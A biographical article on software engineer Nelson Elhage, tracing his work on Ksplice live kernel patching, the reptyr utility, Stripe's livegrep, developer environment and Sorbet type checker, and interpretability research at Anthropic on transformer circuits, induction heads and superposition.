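# Nelson Elhage: from Ksplice and Stripe to interpretability research at Anthropic

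## MIT, Ksplice and low-level Linux work

Nelson Elhage is a software engineer and researcher at the AI company Anthropic. He works on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. He studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and, around mid-2009, joined Ksplice, a start-up his friends had founded to update the core of the Linux operating system without restarting the computer. Oracle bought the company in 2011, and Elhage stayed for roughly a year. He worked on infrastructure and developer tools at the payments company Stripe from late 2012 until around the turn of 2020. He joined Anthropic around spring 2021 and reverse-engineered language models there before moving to pretraining.

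Elhage became interested in the lower layers of computing in college. In Elhage and Liu's *Disassembling and building developer tools, with Nelson Elhage*, an interview by the co-founder of the code-search company Sourcegraph, he describes MIT's operating systems class, in which students write a basic Unix system more or less from scratch and can boot it on their own laptops. He took it with friends from the student computer club, the Student Information Processing Board (SIPB), and says he got into systems programming because everyone around him was doing it. SIPB's membership list of January 2009 names Elhage as vice chairman and includes Jeff Arnold, Tim Abbott, Waseem Daher and Anders Kaseorg, who founded Ksplice. Elhage and Abbott built a Linux server, and Abbott recalls in *Timothy Good Abbott* that hundreds of people at MIT logged in to it every day to read mail and do coursework.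 Elhage also taught short classes, including "How to build an OS" in 2006 and an introduction to the lambda calculus, a minimal mathematical model of computation.

Elhage seems not to have said publicly which degree he took, or when. MIT ESP's *ESP Biography*, a page from the teaching programme that ran those classes, describes him as a junior majoring in computer science and leaves the graduation year blank. He was still a student in January 2009, when he held an office in the club that was open only to students. By 5 July he had a Ksplice email address, to which Arnold (2009) copied *Ksplice updates for Ubuntu 9.04 Jaunty*, a message for the Linux kernel mailing list. Elhage says he joined Ksplice when he graduated, a year after it was founded, so he very probably graduated in 2009.

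### Ksplice

The kernel is the core program of an operating system and controls the hardware and every other program. A computer loads it into memory at start-up and runs that copy until it shuts down. When developers correct a fault, they publish a patch, which is a set of changes to the source code. Installing the corrected kernel changes only the files on disk, so the machine has to restart to run it, which stops every program and drops every network connection. Administrators therefore put updates off, leaving publicly known security holes open.

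Arnold learned this on a server that he and his friends ran at MIT. According to New Venturist's *Jeff Arnold and Waseem Daher*, a security update came out on a Wednesday, Arnold scheduled the restart for three o'clock on Sunday morning, and intruders exploited the hole before then. He made the problem the subject of his master's thesis, supervised by the computer scientist Frans Kaashoek, and announced the software he had invented to Linux developers in April 2008 (Arnold, 2008). In the thesis, *Ksplice* (Arnold, 2008), he thanks Elhage and four others for "useful discussions". Elhage remembers the group in the computer club thinking the work through together, but credits Arnold with the foundation.

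Earlier systems for changing a running kernel needed either a specially prepared kernel or a programmer to write replacement code by hand for every patch. Ksplice needs only the patch and the source of the running kernel, because it works on object code, the machine code that a compiler produces.

Ksplice first compiles the kernel twice, once without the patch (Arnold calls this the "pre" code) and once with it (the "post" code). It then compares the two and puts every function that differs into a module, the standard way to add code to a running Linux kernel. A plain comparison would find differences everywhere, because lengthening one function shifts its neighbours and changes jump distances throughout the file. Arnold avoided most of this with compiler options that put each function and data structure in its own section and leave the addresses to be filled in later.

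Comparing machine code also reveals changes that a comparison of source code would miss. Compilers often "inline" a function, copying its body into the functions that call it. If an update replaced only the function patched in the source, the vulnerable copies would remain in the kernel. The patch also changes the callers' machine code, so Ksplice replaces them too.

The pre code is a reconstruction, so it may differ from the running kernel. For example, the vendor may have built that kernel with another version of the compiler, which inlined different functions. Ksplice therefore compares the pre code with the running code byte by byte. It ignores harmless differences, such as the filler instructions that assemblers insert for alignment, and aborts if anything else fails to match.

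This matching pass has a further use. The new functions must refer to existing functions and variables by address, and a kernel can contain two local functions with the same name. The right address is already present, in encoded form, in the running code. For a relative reference on an x86 processor, the number stored in memory is

val = A + S − P

where S is the address of the function or variable, P the address of the place where the reference sits, and A a small constant set by the compiler. Ksplice knows val, P and A, and so it can compute S = val + P − A. Arnold gives the case of a 2005 patch to a driver function named raw_ioctl. Another part of the kernel had its own raw_ioctl, and on a machine that had loaded only that other part, a tool going by names would have overwritten the wrong function.

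Loading the module puts the new functions in memory, but nothing calls them yet. Ksplice can switch to them only when no thread (a separate line of execution) is partway through an old function, because an old function could otherwise call a new one whose interface the patch had changed. Ksplice briefly takes over all the processors, through a facility that Linux normally uses to suspend the machine or add a processor, and checks every thread. The check fails if any thread is executing an instruction inside a function due for replacement, or if its stack, the record of the calls it still has to finish, contains a return address inside one. If the check succeeds, Ksplice overwrites the start of each old function with a jump to the new one, so later callers run the corrected code. If it fails, Ksplice lets the machine carry on, tries again after a short delay, and abandons the update after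 several failures. The pause lasts 0.7 milliseconds, according to course slides from the University of Washington.

After the update, each call to a replaced function takes a few processor cycles longer. An administrator can reverse the update. Ksplice then checks that no thread is using the new code and removes the jumps.

Ksplice cannot replace functions that are almost always in use, such as the kernel's main scheduling function, where sleeping threads wait. No patch in Arnold's tests required replacing such a function. Patches involving data caused more trouble. If a patch adds a field to a data structure, the new code will encounter old structures that lack the field. Daher's *Say Goodbye to Reboots with Ksplice* gives another example, in which a function that runs only at start-up should have set a flag but did not. Replacing the function has no effect because it will not run again,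 so a programmer has to write extra code that sets the flag when the update is applied. A person must therefore check each patch first, which Arnold estimated would take seconds or a few minutes for most patches.

*Ksplice* (Kaashoek and Arnold, 2009) reports a test of the system on all 64 significant security patches for Linux on 32-bit x86 processors from May 2005 to May 2008. Ksplice could apply 56 of them (88%) with no new code. For the other eight, a programmer had to write an average of about 17 lines per patch, and with those additions Ksplice could apply all 64 without a restart. The earlier thesis covered a shorter period and a stricter design that did not allow extra code, and that version could apply 42 of 50 patches.

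These are good results for the tool's intended purpose, but they do not extend to arbitrary kernel changes, because security fixes are unusually small. Of the 50 patches in the thesis, 30 changed five lines or fewer. In the thesis, a patch counted as successful if the patched kernel kept working without visible problems while it compiled another kernel and handled network traffic, which was an easier test than the tool's years of use on customers' machines.

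The founders started the company in June 2008. New Venturist names four of them, Arnold, Daher, Abbott and Kaseorg, while Elhage speaks of five friends. Elhage writes in Uses This' *Nelson Elhage* that he was "one of the first engineers"; he worked on the patching technology, the build infrastructure and the update distribution system. Ksplice sold a subscription service, Uptrack, that delivered finished updates. Builds and distribution were real engineering problems because each update has to start from the exact source of the customer's kernel, preferably with the same compiler, so every supported kernel version needs its own build. A single cryptographically signed module then works on every machine running that version.

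The company took no equity investment and funded itself partly with prizes and grants from the US National Science Foundation. By about 2010, New Venturist reported, it had 15 employees, more than 600 paying customers and over 100,000 systems running its software. Abbott says the software was on hundreds of thousands of production servers by the time of the sale to Oracle. Many customers were hosting firms, which had untrusted users on their machines and wanted security fixes immediately. Elhage says the team had "accidentally discovered" that it was building a security tool rather than a general convenience for administrators. *Security Impact Ratings Considered Harmful*, a workshop paper he published with six colleagues in 2009, argues against grading bugs by their supposed importance to security.

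### reptyr

In January 2011 Elhage spent about a week writing reptyr, a utility that moves a running program from one terminal to another. Someone who has started a long job over a remote connection can use it to move the job into a session that survives disconnection. According to *reptyr* (2011), the announcement on Elhage's blog Made of Bugs, the tool takes control of the program through ptrace, the interface that debuggers use to stop and alter a process, and forces it to open the new terminal. The tool then makes the program replace the old terminal with the new one in its file descriptors, the numbered handles the program uses to read input and write output.

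Two older tools, screenify and retty, swapped a program's file descriptors to move it to a new terminal, but the move was incomplete. Ctrl-C still worked only from the old terminal, and full-screen programs did not adjust when the user resized the window. This happened because Unix keeps a separate record of each process's "controlling terminal", which governs keyboard interrupts and notices of changes in window size. Swapping the file descriptors does not change that record.

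Changing a process's controlling terminal means getting past several rules, which Elhage explained a month later in another Made of Bugs post, *reptyr* (2011). Unix gathers processes into groups and groups into sessions, and all processes in a session share one controlling terminal. Only a session's leader can take a new terminal, and only if it has none already. A process can become a session leader by starting its own session, but not if it already leads a group, and the shell makes every job it launches the leader of a new group. Programs usually get around this by creating a child process and continuing as the child, but that would mean killing the original process, which Elhage wanted to keep alive. Instead, reptyr makes the target process create a dummy child, puts the child in a new group, and moves the target into that group. The target no longer leads a group, so it can start a session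 and take the new terminal.

A reader pointed out that two other programs, injcode and neercs, already used the trick, and Elhage added this to his announcement.

The method failed for programs with child processes, since reptyr would have had to seize every process and coordinate the switch. Made of Bugs' *New reptyr feature* (2014) describes a mode Elhage added that year to move a whole session without touching the programs in it. A terminal window is one end of a two-way channel, with the shell and its programs at the other. In the new mode, reptyr takes over the window's end from the software that displays it, which requires seizing that software. For a remote login, the software is a server process that once had full privileges and may still hold secret keys in memory. Linux forbids ordinary users to inspect such a process, so the new mode needs administrator rights in that case. The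 restriction confused Elhage at first, but he came to think it "perfectly sound".

### Security research and the Oracle year

Elhage prepared kernel security patches for Ksplice's customers, which led him to look for unknown flaws as a hobby. He found one in KVM, the Linux component that runs virtual machines. The flaw allowed code inside a virtual machine to reach the host computer. He reported it, and it had been fixed for months by the time he presented the work at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences in 2011.

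Elhage was most involved in security during his year at Oracle, when he was working a little less hard. He also decided then not to make it a career. He enjoyed the work but, as he told Liu, found the field "a very toxic community" with large egos and no settled idea of what deserved respect. It was also close to criminals and to firms that sold security flaws to governments and kept them secret. He could not see where the career led, though he grants that others have made good ones. His temperament also played a part. He describes going deep into a subject until he understands it fairly well, then preferring to learn something new.

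At Oracle, Elhage did much the same job as before, but with far more teaching. He had to fit Ksplice into the company's own version of Linux and train an organisation of about 400 people to use it, he says in *Nelson Elhage*, an April 2020 StaffEng interview. Oracle made him an Architect, which he believes was then its highest title for an engineer without managerial duties. He attributes this partly to "acquisition title inflation" and doubts that he would have reached that level otherwise. In the same year he began livegrep, a code search engine. When he left Oracle, Greg Brockman, a former Ksplice intern, recruited him to Stripe.

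Most of the early team also left after a year. Oracle made Ksplice the flagship feature of its Linux but, Abbott notes, stopped releasing the open-source version. SUSE and Red Hat built their own live-patching systems, kGraft and kpatch, which inspired the one now in the standard Linux kernel. Elhage concedes that Ksplice did not achieve its original ambition of giving everyone updates without restarts. He takes more pride in the team, which was still running Ksplice at Oracle about a decade later and included several people the founders' generation had hired.

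## Stripe: code search, developer environments and the Sorbet type checker

Elhage had mentored Greg Brockman at Ksplice. When Brockman, by then an early engineer at Stripe, tried to recruit him, Elhage was "very skeptical at first". Stripe had launched publicly about a year earlier with one narrow product, which let programmers charge credit cards in the United States, in dollars. Elhage recalls in the Elhage and Liu interview that he changed his mind after meeting more of the team, including the founders, Patrick and John Collison. He joined in late 2012, when Stripe had about 30 employees, half of them engineers.

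At Stripe he moved from C and the kernel to Ruby, the language of most of the company's code. His knowledge of the lower layers, which few of his colleagues shared, still made many obscure faults fairly easy to debug. He worked on infrastructure, which meant constantly replacing systems that the fast-growing company had outgrown. As Stripe hired, every new engineer also added code, tests and dependencies that could slow down everyone else. After a few years Elhage was "a little burned out" and took a three-month sabbatical. When he returned, probably in 2016, he joined the team that built tools for Stripe's own developers.

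### Livegrep

One of those tools was livegrep, a code search engine Elhage had begun at Oracle. It searches for matches to a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different strings. For example, `[a-f][0-9]` matches any letter from a to f followed by a digit. Livegrep shows matching lines as the user types.

Google had recently closed Code Search, which offered regular-expression search over public source code. Elhage and his friends wondered how anyone could make such a search fast. In January 2012, Cox (2012) announced an explanation of Google's method in *Regular Expression Article #4*. Elhage already had early versions of livegrep running by then, using a different design.

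The design uses a suffix array, a sorted list of the starting positions of every suffix of a text. The word "banana" has six suffixes. Counting positions from 0 and sorting the suffixes alphabetically gives:

| Start position | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 5 | a |
| 3 | ana |
| 1 | anana |
| 0 | banana |
| 4 | na |
| 2 | nana |

The computer stores only the text and the positions 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2. Every substring of a text is the beginning of some suffix, so searching for "an" means finding the suffixes that begin with "an". Sorting has put them next to each other, in the second and third rows. A binary search, which halves the remaining list at each step, finds the first and last of these rows, and the positions stored there show that "an" occurs at 3 and 1.

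*Regular expression search with suffix arrays* (Elhage, 2015) extends the method to patterns. All suffixes that begin with a letter from a to f also form one block. For `[a-f][0-9]`, livegrep finds that block, splits it into six, one for each letter, and searches each part for suffixes with a digit in second place. Many patterns can be only partly translated into index searches. For `hello.*world`, which allows anything between the two words, livegrep can use an index to find "hello" but not to check whether "world" follows. It therefore treats the positions from the index as candidates and checks the line around each one with RE2, a regular-expression library that Cox wrote.

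Google Code Search used a trigram index instead, as do most of today's regular-expression search engines. The index lists the files that contain each sequence of three characters. This works well for ordinary words but badly for a pattern such as "any hexadecimal string". Each hexadecimal digit has 16 possible values, so the string could begin with any of 16³ = 4,096 trigrams, too many to look up. In the suffix array, the 16 digits form only two ranges per character, 0–9 and a–f. Livegrep still has to split each range before moving on to the next character, and in principle the number of ranges grows exponentially, but most combinations never occur in real code, so Livegrep can discard them.

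Elhage concedes that people may rarely need such searches. A trigram index also typically returns whole files to check, while livegrep's index returns single lines, which leaves less text for the slower final step. This difference probably matters more in daily use, and he believes it partly explains livegrep's speed, though he had not run detailed benchmarks against a trigram engine.

Livegrep's suffix array stores a four-byte position for every one-byte character, so the index and the text together take up about five times the space of the text alone. Livegrep saves some of this space by storing repeated lines only once. Binary search jumps around the array, so in practice the array has to be in memory, whereas a trigram index can stream its lists from disk. New code also cannot simply be added to the end of a sorted array, and Elhage has only "hare-brained schemes" for updating one without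 sorting everything again. His design therefore suits one company's code or the Linux kernel much better than an index of all public software.

Elhage set up a copy of livegrep at Stripe "mostly for fun", and it became popular. Dropbox also ran one, and former Stripe employees have installed it at later employers. Mozilla uses livegrep as one of the backends of Searchfox, its code search site. Patrick McKenzie, a Stripe colleague, wrote in 2019 that the tool "borders on miraculous". Elhage says it has a small but devoted group of users.

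### The developer environment

On the tools team, Elhage worked on the more basic problem of how engineers run the code they have just written. Stripe's services depended on databases, message queues and other programs, each with the right version and settings. Installations on laptops fell out of date. New engineers could lose their first day to setup, and managers who returned to programming after three months found that nothing worked.

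In *Stripe's monorepo developer environment*, Elhage describes the system Stripe had built by 2019. He wrote the account from memory almost five years later, and is confident of the overall picture but not of every detail. It began as a message thread for colleagues at his next job, according to Musings on computer systems' *New blog post* (2024).

Engineers edited code on their laptops, and a background program copied each change to a "devbox", a personal server in the cloud. Stripe configured all devboxes centrally, so when a team made the code depend on a new database, they added it to the shared configuration and nobody else had to install anything. An engineer whose devbox malfunctioned could destroy it with one command and quickly get a new one from a stock of spares.

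Every service had a fixed web address on the devbox. The first request to that address started the service, which then stayed running and restarted whenever a source file it had loaded changed. Engineers could therefore work on any of Stripe's many services while running only the few they needed.

Because copying takes time, an engineer could edit a file, start a test before the new version reached the devbox, and wrongly conclude that the change had not worked. The team fixed this by changing `pay`, the command engineers used to run tests, so that it made the copying program catch up before starting a test. If no file had changed since the current copy began, the copying program waited for that copy to finish and did not start another.

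Under this arrangement, programs that generate or rewrite source code had to run on the laptop, with all the old setup problems, or send their results back from the devbox, which remained awkward and sometimes failed. Some engineers preferred to run everything locally and worried that the new system would break their methods. The team promised not to break those methods deliberately but would not maintain them.

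Elhage contributed to many of these components but does not claim overall credit for them. The first copying script existed by 2012 and had taken less than a day to write. He attributes the later success mainly to Stripe's willingness to staff a team, eventually of perhaps a dozen people, that made the tools reliable and kept them that way. He thinks the expense made sense because Stripe was large, hired quickly and kept most of its code in one place. Elezea's *Toolshed blueprints and why good agents need good devex* (2026) attributes much of the success of Stripe's AI coding agents to development environments and fast checks that the company built for people.

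Elhage argues that counting the hours a faster tool would save can understate the value of a tools team's work, because people change their behaviour when a tool speeds up. If a search becomes twice as fast, they may run twice as many searches and spend just as long on them, so the measured saving is zero even though they are learning more about the code. In *Reflections on software performance*, he gives livegrep as an example. It aims to answer within a tenth of a second, and its users type a rough query, look at the results and adjust it, which he has rarely seen people do with slower search engines.

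His team relied on the judgement of experienced engineers and on a twice-yearly survey of every engineer at Stripe. Team members read every free-text answer and sorted the complaints into themes. Elhage calls the method slow and expensive, and admits that a team whose managers already believe in tools may have nobody checking its work. This weakens his position, because if the benefits of a faster tool are too unpredictable to calculate, a team will also find it hard to tell when it has wasted its time. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, Stripe now "unapologetically measures everything possible" about how it develops software.

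### Sorbet

The tools team's most ambitious project dealt with the Ruby language. Ruby is dynamically typed, so it does not check in advance what kind of data each part of a program will receive. If a method (a named piece of code) expects an invoice and gets a string of text, the error appears only when the program runs and tries to use the string as an invoice. By 2017 Stripe had almost two million lines of Ruby, and engineers were afraid to make sweeping changes. The full test suite took 10 to 15 minutes to run.

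Sorbet is a static type checker, a program that finds such mismatches before the code runs. Programmers describe what a method accepts in a "signature" above it. This is a simplified version of an example in Stripe's *Sorbet*:

```ruby
sig { params(invoice: Invoice).void }
def update_invoice(invoice)
  # ...
end

update_invoice("in_123")
```

According to its signature, the method takes an `Invoice` and returns no useful value. The last line passes the invoice's ID, which is a string, so Sorbet reports "Expected `Invoice` but found `String` for argument `invoice`".

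Without the signature, Sorbet would treat the argument as "untyped" and accept anything. This makes the typing gradual. Typed and untyped code can work together, so a company can add signatures one file at a time. A comment at the top of each file sets how strictly Sorbet checks it, and the `strict` level requires a signature for every method.

Three people started the project. Paul Tarjan had worked at Facebook on Hack, a typed version of the language PHP, and had watched the company add types to an enormous codebase. He had long wanted to do the same at Stripe. Elhage agreed and had always wanted to work on a type system, but had only dabbled in compilers. Stripe then recruited Dmitry Petrashko specifically to write a type checker for Ruby. He had just finished a doctorate in which he built much of the compiler for the programming language Scala 3.

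Elhage remembers that some colleagues thought the plan far too ambitious, asked whether anyone could add types to Ruby at all, and doubted that it was a good use of resources. A manager who had also come from Facebook protected the project until it could show results. Jake Zimmerman, who joined the team a year after it began, instead stresses the demand for a type checker in *History of Sorbet syntax*. He recalls that Stripe's engineers ranked static typing second among eight possible priorities in a survey in early 2017. Both accounts can be true, since engineers could want a type checker and still doubt that three colleagues should write one from scratch.

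The team first tried two existing checkers. RDL had to load all of Stripe's code before it could start, which took minutes, and TypedRuby had so many bugs that fixing them would have meant nearly rewriting it. The team began work on Sorbet in November 2017. Six months later Stripe made it a required part of its automated tests, and in June 2019 the company released it as open source. The team had a head start because Sorbet adopted the type annotations that Stripe's engineers had been writing since November 2016, which Ruby checked while the program ran.

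The doubts about Ruby had some basis, because Ruby programs can create new methods as they run, and no tool can predict all of them from the source. In 2026 Stripe gave this as a reason for choosing which tests to run by recording the files each test opens instead of analysing the code. Sorbet is still useful because it recognises some common cases and can leave the rest untyped.

Sorbet is also very fast. In *Why the Sorbet typechecker is fast*, Elhage reports that it checked about 100,000 lines per second on each processor core. This is partly because the team wrote it in C++, with compact data structures that drew on Petrashko's experience of compilers. The type system also helped. Some type checkers work out what a method returns by analysing its code, which may depend on a chain of other methods. Sorbet relies on the signatures, so it can check each method separately and divide the work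 among all the cores, but programmers have to write more annotations.

Speed affected how engineers used Sorbet, as it had with livegrep. A single test at Stripe often took 10 to 20 seconds, and Sorbet could check the whole codebase in that time, so engineers ran it first. Elhage thinks this also made them more patient when Sorbet complained about code that would have worked. He expected Stripe's growing codebase to need a more complicated design eventually. *Making Sorbet more incremental*, Zimmerman's account of later work on how Sorbet responds to edits, quotes Elhage's defence of the simple design.

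Petrashko wanted from the start to connect Sorbet to engineers' editors, so that they could point at a name to see its type or jump to its definition. Elhage thought this "nice in theory" but doubted the team would get it to work or that people would use it, and Tarjan was not convinced either. The first version of Sorbet only printed a list of errors. When the editor extension arrived, one engineer wrote that it might be the largest improvement to his productivity since he joined Stripe. Elhage now says Petrashko was "absolutely right".

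In his StaffEng interview, Elhage names Sorbet as the project whose impact is easiest to trace. He says that in two years a team of three turned Stripe's code into a "substantially statically typed code base" and changed the daily work of all 600 engineers. Stripe's figures support the claim about the code. Almost four years after Sorbet's introduction, 85% of non-test files in the 15-million-line codebase were at the `strict` level. The evidence for higher productivity is weaker and comes mostly from engineers' own accounts, although Stripe also reports that certain errors, such as misspelt names, have almost disappeared from its live systems.

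Outside Stripe, Sorbet has done best at large companies. Shopify's *RBS support for Sorbet* (2025) reports that Sorbet checks 99% of the company's 75,000 Ruby files and that 71% of its 1.5 million methods have signatures. Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software on Macs, also uses Sorbet. Sorbet was still active in April 2026, when Ecosyste.ms recorded changes to its code.

In a 2023 JetBrains survey, 74% of Ruby developers used no tool for specifying types. Yukihiro Matsumoto, who created Ruby, rejected Sorbet's approach around 2020, according to *Ruby typing 2024*, and backed RBS, which keeps types in separate files. Zimmerman, who has worked on Sorbet full time for years, calls its signature syntax "ugly", and nearly 75% of the developers Shopify surveyed wanted something friendlier. Shopify therefore modified Sorbet to read the shorter RBS notation from comments in the code. Comments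 have no effect when a program runs, so this notation lacks the checks that signatures perform at that stage. Zimmerman considers those checks essential, but Shopify had already switched them off in its live systems because they slowed the code down.

### Payment Architecture and Llama

After Sorbet, Elhage moved to Payment Architecture, a team of three or four senior engineers who looked after the code at the centre of Stripe's business. They designed data models, which define how software represents things such as payments, that could support existing and planned products. They also had to divide the code so that teams in different offices and time zones could each own a part of it. Much of the work was writing design documents, persuading other teams to adopt them and helping those teams convert their code. Elhage suggests that this work might matter more than Sorbet in the long run, but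 calls the argument for that "more nebulous".

He had led an earlier attempt at such work, a six-month plan in which several teams tried to fix weaknesses in Stripe's data models. The teams did good work, he says, but the plan was "much less transformative than anyone hoped". He accepts part of the responsibility and attributes the rest to problems that were too hard for the time and staff available. The plan still earned him his last promotion at Stripe. He attributes the promotion to the plan's visibility, because he does not think the work was better than what he did in other periods.

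Elhage later returned to the problem of slow tools in a personal project, Llama. A large program can have thousands of source files, most of which can be compiled independently of one another. Llama sends the files to Lambda, an Amazon service that runs short jobs on many rented machines at once. Elhage, who calls Llama an experiment, used it to compile LLVM, a large collection of compiler software, in 90 seconds.

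## Reverse-engineering transformers at Anthropic

Elhage joined Anthropic's interpretability team around spring 2021. The company was then doing only research, though it expected to sell products eventually. In his interview with Liu, he says people usually treat large AI models as black boxes and are glad when one trains successfully, without asking how it works. His new colleagues assumed that models behave in intelligible ways, and they regarded any failure to understand one as "a bug in our understanding". This suited Elhage, who likes to understand the systems he uses down to the hardware, as he had written in his blog post "Computers can be understood".

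He was also impressed by his colleague Chris Olah, who with collaborators had worked out what many parts of an image-recognition network compute. They found, for example, neurons that respond to curves. Elhage had not realised how much anyone could know about such a network, and he told his and Liu's listeners that the work "really changed my perspective". He called it an "open question" how far the research agenda would go, but he expected to learn more by digging until something made sense than by adjusting settings to see whether a model trained.

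The work also resembled the security research he had done at Ksplice. In *Transformers for software engineers*, an April 2022 post on Made of Bugs, he compares interpretability research to reverse-engineering a large program without its source code. Researchers can record every number inside a model as it runs, but they want to find algorithms that a person can follow and use to predict what the model will do. He adds that Anthropic was at least as short of engineering skill as of machine learning expertise.

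### The transformer as a data structure

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next in a text, then converts the scores into probabilities. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Elhage's post explains transformers by building one in the programming language Rust, with the dimensions of OpenAI's GPT-3.

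The model first looks up each token in a table to get a vector of 12,288 numbers for that position. Elhage's team calls these vectors the residual stream. They then pass through 96 blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer, and the model computes the logits from the final vectors.

Elhage thinks of each vector as an "opaque data structure", meaning that layers can access its contents only through two fixed operations. A layer can query the vector by taking its dot product with another vector, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results into one number. It can also update the vector by adding another vector to it. For example, if an early layer marks plural nouns by adding a certain vector, a later layer can query with the same vector and get a high number when the noun is plural. No layer overwrites the stream, so information stays there unless a later layer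 subtracts it.

An MLP layer is a set of neurons. Each neuron makes one query, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, and adds its output vector, scaled by the function's value. The neurons work on one position at a time. Only the attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of many attention heads working in parallel.

Elhage calls the structure opaque because the individual numbers should have no meaning of their own. If someone rotated all the vectors and adjusted the model's weights to match, the model would behave exactly as before.

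### Attention heads and induction

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied the simplest transformers they could, with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. Standard descriptions of an attention head use four matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. The paper groups them into two pairs that can be studied separately. If x_j is the vector at position j, the head adds this to the vector at position i:

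Σ_j A_ij · (W_O W_V) x_j

The weights A_ij determine how strongly position i "attends" to each position j. The head computes them from the scores

x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

and rescales them to be positive and add up to 1. The product W_Qᵀ W_K, called the QK circuit, therefore determines where the head looks. The product W_O W_V, called the OV circuit, determines what it copies from there. Nobody would run a model in this form. By the formulas in Elhage's blog post, a head in GPT-3 would need about 1,900 times as many multiplications.

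In a model with one attention layer, the researchers could multiply the matrices into tables that relate tokens directly to each other. These tables explained some odd errors. A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its QK circuit links "in" and "at" to "keep", its OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and neither circuit connects all three words. Such a table has about 2.5 billion entries, so the researchers compared their understanding of the model to knowing how to query a large database.

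With two layers, the heads can combine into something closer to an algorithm. Suppose each word is one token, and a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, much later, "Mrs" again. The pattern is A B … A, and the model should predict B.

1. A head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token forward. The vector at "Dursley" now also records that the previous token was "Mrs".
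2. At the second "Mrs", a head in the second layer searches for positions whose previous token was "Mrs". Its QK circuit gives a high score to "Dursley".
3. The OV circuit of the second head copies "Dursley" and raises its logit as the next token.

The second head is an induction head. It needs the first because a head's score for a pair of positions depends only on the vectors at those positions, so the vector at "Dursley" must already contain information about its neighbour. To check that the heads were not relying on familiar word pairs, the researchers gave the model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions.

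The team later found a bug in its software that had hidden some of the connections between heads. Two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the mechanism was somewhat more complicated than the three steps above. The larger limitation was that the models had no MLP layers, which hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues called this omission "a major weakness" of the work.

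Elhage is the paper's first author, but its contribution statement credits Olah with leading the project, discovering induction heads and writing the draft. Elhage created the small models that Olah and Neel Nanda analysed. He also found neurons that seem to erase information from the residual stream, which helped the team see the stream as a channel through which layers communicate. His main engineering contribution was Garcon, a tool for reading the internal values of a model of any size. The statement calls Garcon the "crucial piece" of software behind the analysis.

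### Induction heads in larger models

The next paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), examined 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters to see whether induction heads matter in realistic models. It proposed that induction heads produce most "in-context learning", a model's ability to make better predictions as it reads more of a text. Catherine Olsson, the lead researcher, and Elhage discussed the work on The Gradient's podcast (*Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage*, 2022).

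To measure this ability, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* compares the model's average loss, or prediction error, at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Early in training, the gap was below 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss). It then rose abruptly to about 0.4, meaning the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never showed the jump.

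To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or only appear at the same time, the team also altered the models. Elhage built and analysed models in which each head could blend information about the previous token into its search, so that even a single layer could perform induction. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier. The researchers also removed attention heads one at a time and found that, in small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads.

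The evidence for large models is weaker because it is mainly correlational. Removing heads one at a time from the largest models would have taken too much computation. Other combinations of heads might form at the same time as induction heads and account for much of the in-context learning. Some induction heads in the largest model did more than copy, and one helped to translate between English, French and German, but a few examples cannot show what share of in-context learning such heads provide. The measure of in-context learning is also broad. It counts any improvement in prediction over the course of a text, whereas many researchers use the term to mean picking up a specific task from a few examples.

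Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently tested the mechanism in two-layer models. He replaced the first head's attention with a perfect "look at the previous token" rule, which preserved 99% of the head's benefit to the model. A simple rule for the induction head preserved about 65%, and allowing for longer matches raised this to about 75%. The basic account is therefore right but leaves about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

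### Superposition

The MLP layers remained hard to interpret because many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. The team suspected superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space with many dimensions contains a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, so a network can use each direction for a different feature with slight interference between them.

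Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in networks small enough to analyse completely. The input x is a list of n made-up features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

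x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants. Training minimises the loss

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network could use W = [1, 0], which keeps the first feature and discards the second. It could also use W = [1, −1], which stores the features in opposite directions. With b = 0, the second choice gives h = x₁ − x₂ and these results:

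| Input x | Stored number h | Reconstruction x′ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (0, 0.6) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0) |

If only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, but if both are active, they interfere and the reconstruction is poor. Without ReLU, the first input would come back as (0.8, −0.8), and the false second value would cancel the benefit of storing an extra feature.

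Sparsity determines which choice is better. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I. Keeping b at zero, the average losses are

W = [1, 0]: I·p/3

W = [1, −1]: (1 + I)·p²/6

Superposition has the lower loss when p is less than 2I/(1 + I). If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, it is worth storing only if the features are active less than about 18% of the time. The loss from discarding a feature is proportional to p, while the loss from interference is proportional to p², because it arises only when both features are active.

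At the boundary, the best solution jumps from one arrangement to the other. The researchers call this a phase change, and they saw it in both the calculations and trained networks. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly and found that some transitions are gradual. He also found another solution, in which the network stores both features in the same direction. It occurs when the features are important and often active.

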